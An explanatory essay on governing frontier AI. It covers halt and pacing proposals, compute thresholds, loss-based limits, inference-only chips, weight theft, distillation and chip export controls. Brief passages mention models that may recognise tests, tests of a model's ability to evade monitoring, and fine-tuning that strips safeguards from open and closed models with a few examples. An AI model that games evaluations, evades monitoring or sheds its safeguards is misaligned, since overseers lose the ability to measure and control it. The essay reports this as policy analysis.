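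Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would have drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also admit that existing chips shorten a country's breakout time, the time it would need to build a superintelligence after it stopped complying. Destroying the chips could lengthen that time to a decade or more, but people would lose the use of today's AI. The halt might also fail. Leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build a superintelligence first. The researchers accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the halt, but a reader who thinks the chance is far lower will probably consider the drawbacks too great.

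They do not expect governments to adopt the full agreement soon. They would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add the restrictions as political support grew.

### Slowing down without stopping

The campaign to slow AI development, which its supporters call "pacing", has more support inside the AI companies than the halt MIRI proposes. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that developers might agree to limit how much AI capabilities grow each year. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work, and the other developers would pause too. They would all resume once they had adequate precautions.

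The idea became much more prominent in July 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). At one early count it had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now, so the headline of Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, overstates their request. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that this narrower request helped make the statement popular, because people could sign it without agreeing on whether the time to slow down had come.

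Some signatories had serious doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because a planned approach seemed better than a panicked response to a crisis. The petition shows that many people who build frontier AI want governments to be able to slow it down, but it doesn't settle who would decide on a slowdown or how anyone would check compliance.

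Amodei's September essay answers more of these questions, with three proposals. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee so that they could check whether it followed its own safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress, with government help where competition law or other rules stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek whatever agreements they could reach with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to work on alignment. He considers the 2023 calls for a pause premature because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

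*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law for frontier developers. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei prefers limits on capability to limits on compute. Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain abilities until their safety had improved to match, but he suggests no values for the thresholds. Measuring ability is more direct than counting operations, but much harder if models can recognise a test.

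Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this plan by itself. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day waiting period. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly short, and supposes for the sake of argument that runaway self-improvement would take six generations of models. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Both totals are generous estimates of the delay, because a company could keep using its older models to develop new ones while it waited.

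Others think pacing is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits and he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wishes Amodei would say whether he would support a pause that included every country. With such a pause, the fear of authoritarian states would be much weaker, and Amodei and MIRI would mostly disagree about whether anyone knows how to build such systems safely.

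The international part of Amodei's plan is the least developed. He has a plan for an American law, but for now he only hopes for an international agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and to stop its companies from distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs of American ones). He would be asking China to cooperate on safety while the United States tried to keep it behind. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance. Trump also rejected a slowdown.

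### The danger of concentrated power

All these proposals would give someone the power to stop others from building AI, and critics disagree about who would be most dangerous with that power.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, worries that an agreement among the leading AI companies could protect them from competition. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slowing it down. Amodei replies that companies' promises are not enough and that the rules should be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and medicines. The rules would apply only to frontier companies, so small competitors would avoid the cost of complying. But someone outside the companies has to see what they are doing, and Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

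A coalition of democracies would leave out most of the world. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a body with UN involvement that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Countries especially exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting its standards. This body would have a better claim to speak for the people it affected, but it might do very little, since most governments at the Geneva dialogue were more interested in getting AI than in limiting it. Scher and colleagues instead keep their council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Unlike the NPT, their agreement would put the same limits on the leading powers as on everyone else, though only the leading powers would vote on those limits.

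MIRI's plan also raises the most serious concerns about civil liberties, because governments would track researchers, gather AI chips in a few places and decide what scientists may publish. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. Their main reply is that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, they expect between one and ten people would end up in charge of the most powerful technology in history. To limit abuse, they also suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control, transparency, and asylum for whistleblowers.

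The comparison is convincing only to people who think superintelligence is a real prospect. Anyone who doubts that would see certain harm from the surveillance and only a speculative benefit. The safeguards also protect governments better than they protect people. An American veto could stop the council from acting against the United States, but it would not help a Chinese researcher whom both governments wanted to silence.

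A joint developer would concentrate power even more, because it would own the most capable AI and have the right to forbid others from building it. Belfield argues that a project shared by several governments would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a single state or a large technology company. That would depend on whether the smaller partners could overrule the United States. The halt proposed by Scher and colleagues could also lead to this concentration of power, since one of their possible conditions for ending it is a globally monitored project to develop AI.

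## Computing power as the thing to be counted

Most plans for limiting frontier AI, including MIRI's halt and Belfield's chip agreement, depend on controlling AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compute suits this purpose better than data, algorithms or finished models. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs buildings and a lot of electricity, suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, and a rule can specify the amount of computing as a number. All three reasons also apply to the production of fissile material.

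### How far a chip resembles uranium

The nuclear comparison is closest at the factory, because so few firms can make AI chips. According to a Mint article by three of the researchers behind a plan to pause AI training, one of ASML's most advanced lithography machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. TSMC dominates the step that packages processors with their memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could currently follow every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, and could halt production if tracking failed.

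A country that wanted to escape these controls would have to rebuild the whole supply chain at home. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, says China has probably come closest but still needs foreign components. Fithian adds that chips leave long paper trails because they are expensive. A business that buys $10 million worth of them will tell the tax authorities, since it would otherwise lose a large deduction. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group with no inspection powers, has estimated the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them.

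Chips are much less like uranium once they leave the factory, because households and businesses of all kinds buy and use them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Less specialised chips are far more numerous. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and developers could easily use these for AI too, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026).

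Training a model does not use up the chips, so a developer with half as many can train the same model in twice the time. By contrast, a state with half the plutonium it needs for a bomb cannot make one by waiting. In this respect, a limit on chips is like the limit on centrifuges in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which restricted how fast Iran could enrich uranium.

Inspectors would also have to find out what each chip was computing, because chips have no equivalent of uranium's enrichment level to separate permitted uses from forbidden ones.

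### What a compute threshold limits

Since the chips are legal, most proposals limit the amount of computing used to train a single model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. In 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari notes that regulators have relied on the developers' own figures, with no independent way to check them.

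Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose much lower limits. They would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and monitor those above $10^{22}$. They chose low numbers because nobody knows how large a run has to be before the model becomes dangerous. Two open-weight models from 2025 already exceed the upper limit. Training took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about $5 \times 10^{24}$ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

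One can convert these limits into chips. A good chip of the 2022 generation sustains about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second in practice, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the chip-days for a run of $10^{24}$ are

$$\frac{10^{24}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 86{,}400} \approx 29{,}000$$

| Size of run | Chip-days | One way to do it |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | 290 | 16 chips for 18 days |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 29,000 | 1,000 chips for 29 days |
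| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 2.9 million | 100,000 chips for 29 days |

An owner of 16 chips of this speed, the most that MIRI's agreement would leave unmonitored, could secretly reach the lower limit in under three weeks but would need about five years to reach the upper one. A group with 1,000 chips, only about one in 20,000 of the world's stock, could reach the upper limit in a month. By comparison, inspectors at a plutonium plant accept a measurement uncertainty of one in 100.

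The largest runs are far harder to hide. Fithian thinks OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. At the speed assumed here, that comes to between 4 and 6 × $10^{26}$ FLOP, and OpenAI's newer chips would have done more. Anyone hiding such a run would have to convince others for months that a data centre of this size was doing something else.

### Getting the same ability from less computing

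Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of compute buys, and it rises as researchers find better training methods and data. To measure such trends, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a single scale, which lets them compare models of different years even if the models never took the same test. They estimate that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If a capability costs $C_0$ FLOP today, then after $t$ years it costs

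$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{6^{t}}$$

A capability that requires $10^{26}$ FLOP to train today would therefore require $10^{24}$ after $\ln 100 / \ln 6 \approx 2.6$ years. 1,000 chips could then do in a month what had taken 100,000. In the same time, the requirement for a capability that takes $10^{24}$ FLOP today would fall to $10^{22}$, and anyone with 16 chips could train a model with that capability without asking permission.

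The rate is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The hundredfold fall would take a little over four years at the lowest rate and less than 14 months at the highest. Progress can also be sudden, and inspectors would have little warning of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2.

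Better methods do not reach everyone at once, because companies keep many of them secret. One developer can therefore need several times as much compute as another to reach the same capability. The figure of eight kilograms of plutonium is also rough, but it depends much less on who is building the bomb.

There is also pressure to raise thresholds, because developers keep using more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either deal with many models or keep raising their thresholds. Raising a threshold makes sense if the aim is to watch only the leading developers, but keeping a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's reach requires lowering it.

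### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had taken fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and some had used considerably fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Outsiders had generally assumed higher figures.

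A rule that begins at $10^{26}$ would therefore miss most of the year's models from Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Anthropic had called that number a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian AI law. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish now says that a threshold of $10^{26}$ alone can miss capable models and did not cover the Hugging Face incident, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June the company has recommended $10^{25}$ instead. McCandlish believes the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he thinks its training is more efficient.

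MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP might still have stopped these models, but not for as long as people had assumed. If a frontier model took $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, for example, and the compute needed to match it fell sixfold each year, a developer could train its equal within the limit after about 20 months. For a model that took $10^{26}$ FLOP, this would take about a year longer.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), by a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. The commenter calls the figure really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute, since clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replies that "most" models may not include the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable. This reading is fair, but it helps the case for a compute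 limit only if the smaller models are harmless.

A developer without Anthropic's methods could not get the same results from the same number of operations. Anthropic also needed chips for the experiments that produced those methods, and a threshold for single training runs does not count the computing used in those experiments. McCandlish still regards compute as an important basis for AI research. The disclosure weakens the case for limiting the final training run more than the case for tracking all of a developer's chips.

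### Computing after training

A training limit also doesn't restrict the computing used to run a finished model. A model trained within the limit could become more capable without another training run if it used more computing on each problem. Sixteen chips have enough raw speed to produce almost three billion tokens a day with a model of 100 billion weights, although in practice memory would slow them down.

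Barnett thinks inspectors may have to monitor how people run models if longer running times make them dangerous. If running a model for that long takes a great deal of compute, only large clusters could do it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. But a few chips are enough to run a frontier model, so once somebody had trained a dangerous one, inspectors would have to monitor even very small clusters.

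If the model could do AI research, it could use those few chips to look for more efficient training methods, and each discovery would reduce the number of chips anyone needed for the next forbidden run.

### Lowering the limits and restricting research

One fix is to lower the threshold as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts revise it regularly, using a broad set of capability tests. When a model matched an earlier one's results with less compute, the panel would lower the threshold. Regulators would need the power to change the threshold quickly, as the European Commission has under the AI Act.

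However, lowering the threshold would soon make monitoring intrusive. If 16 unmonitored chips are safe today and efficiency rises sixfold a year, fewer than three are safe after one year, and even one is too many after two years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could extend monitoring to people's home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

Koopmanschap and Barten looked at which part of an inspection regime would fail first as the threshold fell. Inspectors could still track new chips from the factory and watch chips in declared data centres, because they can follow each chip individually. They would have much more trouble finding chips already hidden, since a small data centre looks like any other building. Each reduction in the threshold would give them more buildings to consider. Developers might also divide a run among many small sites, each with few enough chips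 to escape monitoring.

Barnett thinks governments would also need some restrictions on research, like those in MIRI's agreement, if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. But research takes far fewer chips than a frontier training run, so it is easier to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a state might develop forbidden methods on a secret cluster and then use them for training in its large, monitored data centres. Inspectors could use software to search everything AI models produce for forbidden research, but this would give them high confidence only if it covered virtually every cluster that could run such a model.

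A cap on training without limits on research has another drawback. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn that companies would keep discovering better methods that they were not allowed to use fully. AI could then advance very quickly if governments later relaxed the cap or one company broke it. Thieves might also steal the unused methods. The three writers still favour a cap, because even a temporary one gains time and governments might lift it gradually.

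### Measuring ability directly

If the same compute buys more ability each year, regulators could try to limit the ability itself. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested doing this with a measure that developers already use, called pretraining loss. They show a model text it has not seen before and record the probability $p_i$ that it gives to each correct next token. Over $T$ tokens, the loss is

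$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p_i$$

A lower loss means better predictions. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below certain loss values until they could understand and monitor their models better. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss would not go out of date when somebody found a way to reach it with less computing power.

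But loss measures only the prediction phase of training. The reinforcement learning that follows, which rewards a model for good answers, can add a lot of ability without changing the loss. Kaplan's reply to Pachocki compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of general capability. The figures come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
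|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and from letting models reason for longer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

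Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones, so auditors would have to read the training programs and data.

Kaplan would combine several checks, including tests of the finished model's general abilities and its ability to evade monitoring, along with the resident auditors and waiting periods that Amodei also proposes. Regulators would learn more from these checks than from a count of operations. But the checks mostly apply to a finished model, whose weights someone could already have copied, while a compute threshold applies before training starts, when a government can still stop the model from being built.

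*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) therefore recommends compute as a first filter. A developer planning a large training run would have to notify the regulator, and tests would then show what further precautions the model required. This works well for national laws, where missing an occasional small but dangerous model may be tolerable, but it is less suitable for a treaty that has to prevent such models altogether.

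### Chips that cannot train a model

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed changing the chips themselves. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Owners would phase out their old chips as the new ones became available. The pause might last ten years, and scientists could still use some old chips for declared research at internationally supervised sites. The researchers assume that the United States and China both want a pause, provided each can check that the other is complying.

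The plan is possible because training requires some operations that running a model does not, and the new chips would restrict those operations. The strictest version would build the weights of one approved model permanently into the circuits. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes an existing chip with built-in weights, made by the company Taalas, that produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, around ten times as fast as a general AI chip. Few customers now want a chip tied to one model, because a better model soon replaces that model. A pause on new models would remove much of this disadvantage.

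Inference-only chips would let inspectors draw a distinction similar to the one between reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors could tell from a chip's design that it was unsuitable for training, without learning what its owner was computing. This would address one of the worst weaknesses in the comparison between chips and uranium. However, nobody could retrain a model built into a chip if the model turned out to have a dangerous flaw.

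The millions of chips already in use are harder to deal with, and the researchers acknowledge that the pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census of them. Until owners had replaced these chips, inspectors would have to make sure that nobody used them for training. One method, which MIRI's draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website permits, is to slow the connections between chips. Governments would also have to watch the chip factories closely and stop the owners of approved models from exploiting their monopoly.

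Ten years is also a long time for a plan that depends on hidden chips being too few to matter. If efficiency kept rising sixfold a year, it would grow about 60-million-fold over the decade, and a single old chip could match a $10^{26}$ run in 70 minutes. At threefold a year, it would take seven weeks. Progress would probably slow greatly if few chips were available for experiments, and the researchers say that the length of the pause depends on the pace of these gains. But unless progress stopped completely, the same hidden chips would become more dangerous every year, so the census would have to be most accurate for the chips that were hardest to find.

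## Why AI software spreads more easily than nuclear material

Even a complete census of chips would not show where the models trained on them had gone. Model weights, training methods, and abilities that someone can copy by studying a model's answers can also spread from a leading AI developer. Nuclear non-proliferation uses supplier controls for equipment, physical protection for fissile material and secrecy for weapon designs, all of which have some use in AI. But a state that obtains a leaked bomb design still needs fissile material to build the bomb, whereas a leaked weights file already contains a finished model.

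### Weights that nobody can recall

Companies can protect weights much as nuclear plants protect plutonium, with guards, locked rooms and checks on whatever leaves the building. They can also encrypt the weights and give very few employees access to them. Limiting outgoing traffic helps too, because model files are large and would take longer to steal. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about 4 kilobytes, so servers that send out a million answers a day transmit about 4 gigabytes. If the company capped outgoing traffic at that level, a thief who used the entire allowance would need 50 days to extract a 200-gigabyte model.

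If the protection fails, the authorities can sometimes get nuclear material back. In 2006 police in Georgia caught a smuggler with about 80 grams of highly enriched uranium, and nobody else could use it after that. Police who seized a stolen copy of an AI model would not know how many other copies existed. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but people kept sharing them.

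A developer that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up control of it. Each download is a complete working model that runs without any contact with its maker. Users can share it, compress it or train it further, and a search for exact copies would miss the altered versions. The UN Panel points out that the producer of an open-weight model cannot revoke access, monitor how people use the model or intervene if they misuse it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can do all of this. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that Anthropic disabled two models in June 2026 after the US Commerce Department asked it to bar foreign nationals from using them. If Anthropic had already published the weights, it could not have disabled the copies people had downloaded.

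### Learning from a model's answers

People who cannot get a model's weights can still copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). They send the teacher many questions, save the answers, discard the bad ones and train the student on the rest.

The original form of distillation also uses the probabilities behind each answer. If the teacher gives token $v$ a probability $q_v$ of coming next, and the student gives it $p_v$, training reduces

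$$L = -\sum_v q_v \ln p_v$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. A company can make copying harder by hiding these probabilities from its customers. But the text alone can teach a student a great deal, especially if it includes the teacher's reasoning.

Distillation takes little compute because the teacher model has already produced good answers. Training a model with 100 billion weights on a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, roughly one three-thousandth of the compute used for the original training in the earlier example. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its R1 model, to make several smaller models better at reasoning.

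Nuclear controls never had to deal with customers copying a product by using it, since someone who buys electricity from a nuclear power station learns nothing about how to build one. The closest nuclear tool is suppliers' screening of customers. An AI company can likewise refuse users from certain countries and look for accounts that ask suspiciously many questions. But someone copying a model can divide the questions among many accounts, most of which will look like ordinary customers' accounts.

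The student model must already be fairly capable, and it learns only what the teacher's answers contain. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was far behind the leading US models at attacking computer systems, although it set a new record for open-weight models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If so, the likely reason is that American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so anyone copying their models would collect few good examples. Refusing dangerous requests may therefore slow the spread of dangerous abilities as well as their direct misuse.

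### Training methods and bomb designs

Governments have tried to keep nuclear weapon designs secret since the 1940s, with poor results. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime American bomb project, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no nuclear weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and they produced a credible design in about three years. Later the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Libya also received drawings of a bomb.

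These leaks did less damage than they might have, because the recipients still needed fissile material. Libya had the drawings but never produced any highly enriched uranium, and it gave up its programme in 2003.

Training methods leak in similar ways, through publications, spies and researchers who change employers. Some methods are simple enough to explain over lunch. A developer that learns a new method can use it at once if it has chips and data, and every serious competitor has some of both. Secrecy can give the inventor a lead, but once a method leaks, there is no scarce material to keep competitors from using it.

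A country that downloads an open-weight model can use and modify it, but does not learn everything it would need to build a better one. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that outsiders can see the model's structure, but Chinese developers usually keep their training data and training code private.

### The case for open models

Because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, a government or hospital can rely on it without worrying that a foreign company will cut off access. The UN Panel adds that sensitive data can stay in the country and that local developers can adapt the model to their needs.

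This matters most to countries with few chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which companies rent out computing. Only 30 countries had regions with AI chips. The United States and China together had 49 of these regions, compared with 52 in the rest of the world. A country without such a region can still download a small model and run it on ordinary servers.

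Open weights also allow more scrutiny. Researchers can train software to read a model's internal activity and judge whether the model is being honest. Anyone can try this on an open-weight model, but the UN Panel notes that outsiders can do it on a closed model only if the company gives them deeper access than usual.

Open models do less to reduce dependence on the United States and China, because Chinese companies make most of the best ones. A country can keep using its current model forever, but it still depends on those companies, and on the Chinese government, for the next one.

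The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that users can remove its safeguards. Gomes reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found this takes only minutes and a few dozen training examples. The government testers did not need to retrain Kimi K3, which helped them with cyberattacks without refusing.

Gomes nevertheless argues that restricting open models may make AI less safe, because people who cannot get a model legally will turn to smugglers, offshore providers or unapproved tools, where nobody can monitor them. Gomes cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that their employees used forbidden AI tools. The survey shows that bans are hard to enforce, but an employee who secretly uses a chatbot to write emails poses little security threat. The argument is stronger when one country restricts its models and another publishes equally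 good ones, because users can switch. If none of the leading developers published their weights, users would have no equivalent to switch to for at least some months.

Gomes also observes that closed models have the same weakness if their owners let customers train them. In one experiment, Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI could then detect the method, block the customer or withdraw the training service. Meta could do none of this for Llama 2, the open-weight model in the same experiment. Gomes would rather keep the weights open and build controls into the chips that run them. Such controls could help with future chips but not with the millions already in use.

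### Chip controls without a treaty

US export controls on chips are the closest thing AI has to a non-proliferation regime. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A year later it tightened the limits to stop companies from selling chips designed to fall just below them, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

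The nuclear suppliers' lists depend on promises that most of their customers made in the NPT. China has made no such promise about AI. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling the restricted chips is not illegal in China. American officials therefore have to stop the chips before they reach China, because they cannot expect Chinese authorities to help afterwards.

The United States can also change its chip export rules without consulting other countries. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, an advanced chip but not its best, with a 25 per cent fee for the US government. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau then adopted case-by-case review for chips up to about that speed (BIS, 2026). According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), the conditions include independent testing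 in the United States and proof that the buyer screens its own customers. Nuclear suppliers have also made exceptions, including one for India in 2008, but every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had to agree to it.

Between December 2025 and May 2026 the department approved the sale of 879,000 chips to Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military ties. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* attributes these figures to a congressional committee. An official said in July that very few had been shipped, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

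### How many chips got through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022.) The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips could complete a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in under five days if somebody gathered them in one place.

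Epoch AI reached the estimate in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. It also estimated the number of dealers in China and how much each sold, which gave 700,000. The two results are close, but both depend on guesses. For example, investigators might have detected anything from 10 to 80 per cent of the diversion.

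Each of the 879,000 licensed chips is at least as fast as an H100, so together they would still provide more computing power than the median estimate for everything smuggled by the end of 2025. If the exporters had delivered them all, the government's decisions would have weakened the controls more than smuggling had.

A nuclear inspector would recognize some of the alleged methods. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two others with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers, of which at least $510 million worth allegedly reached China. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to the FBI, the defendants set up fake equipment to satisfy auditors who came to count the servers. A seal or a unique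 identity number on each chip would have made this harder.

Simple accounting can also reveal missing chips. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Neither gap proves smuggling, but an IAEA inspector would raise the alarm without waiting for proof if a third of a plant's plutonium were missing.

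Chinese companies could also use advanced chips legally by renting them abroad. A company that trains a model in Singapore can download the weights, whereas a country that pays a foreign plant to enrich its uranium has to ship the product home, where inspectors can check it. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap by requiring a licence to supply data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese firms. It also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule abolishes a control on exporting the most advanced model weights, which the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

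### China's draft controls on models

China has moved towards controlling the models themselves. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed restrictions on exporting 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents, chip designs and computing clusters. Developers would need a licence to export the weights or private core technology of a model that meets any of the following conditions:

- its training took at least $10^{26}$ FLOP;
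- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by 20 October, but four, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. A developer could avoid the second threshold by building a slightly smaller model. The ranking is harder to avoid, but the draft does not say which organisation's ranking would count.

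The commerce ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control and prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk thinks the rules for frontier models mainly protect Chinese intellectual property.

China's proposed AI export controls include generous exemptions. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. They could therefore still distil the models. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would also be exempt, and future exports for open-source development could receive automatic licences once the developer had registered them.

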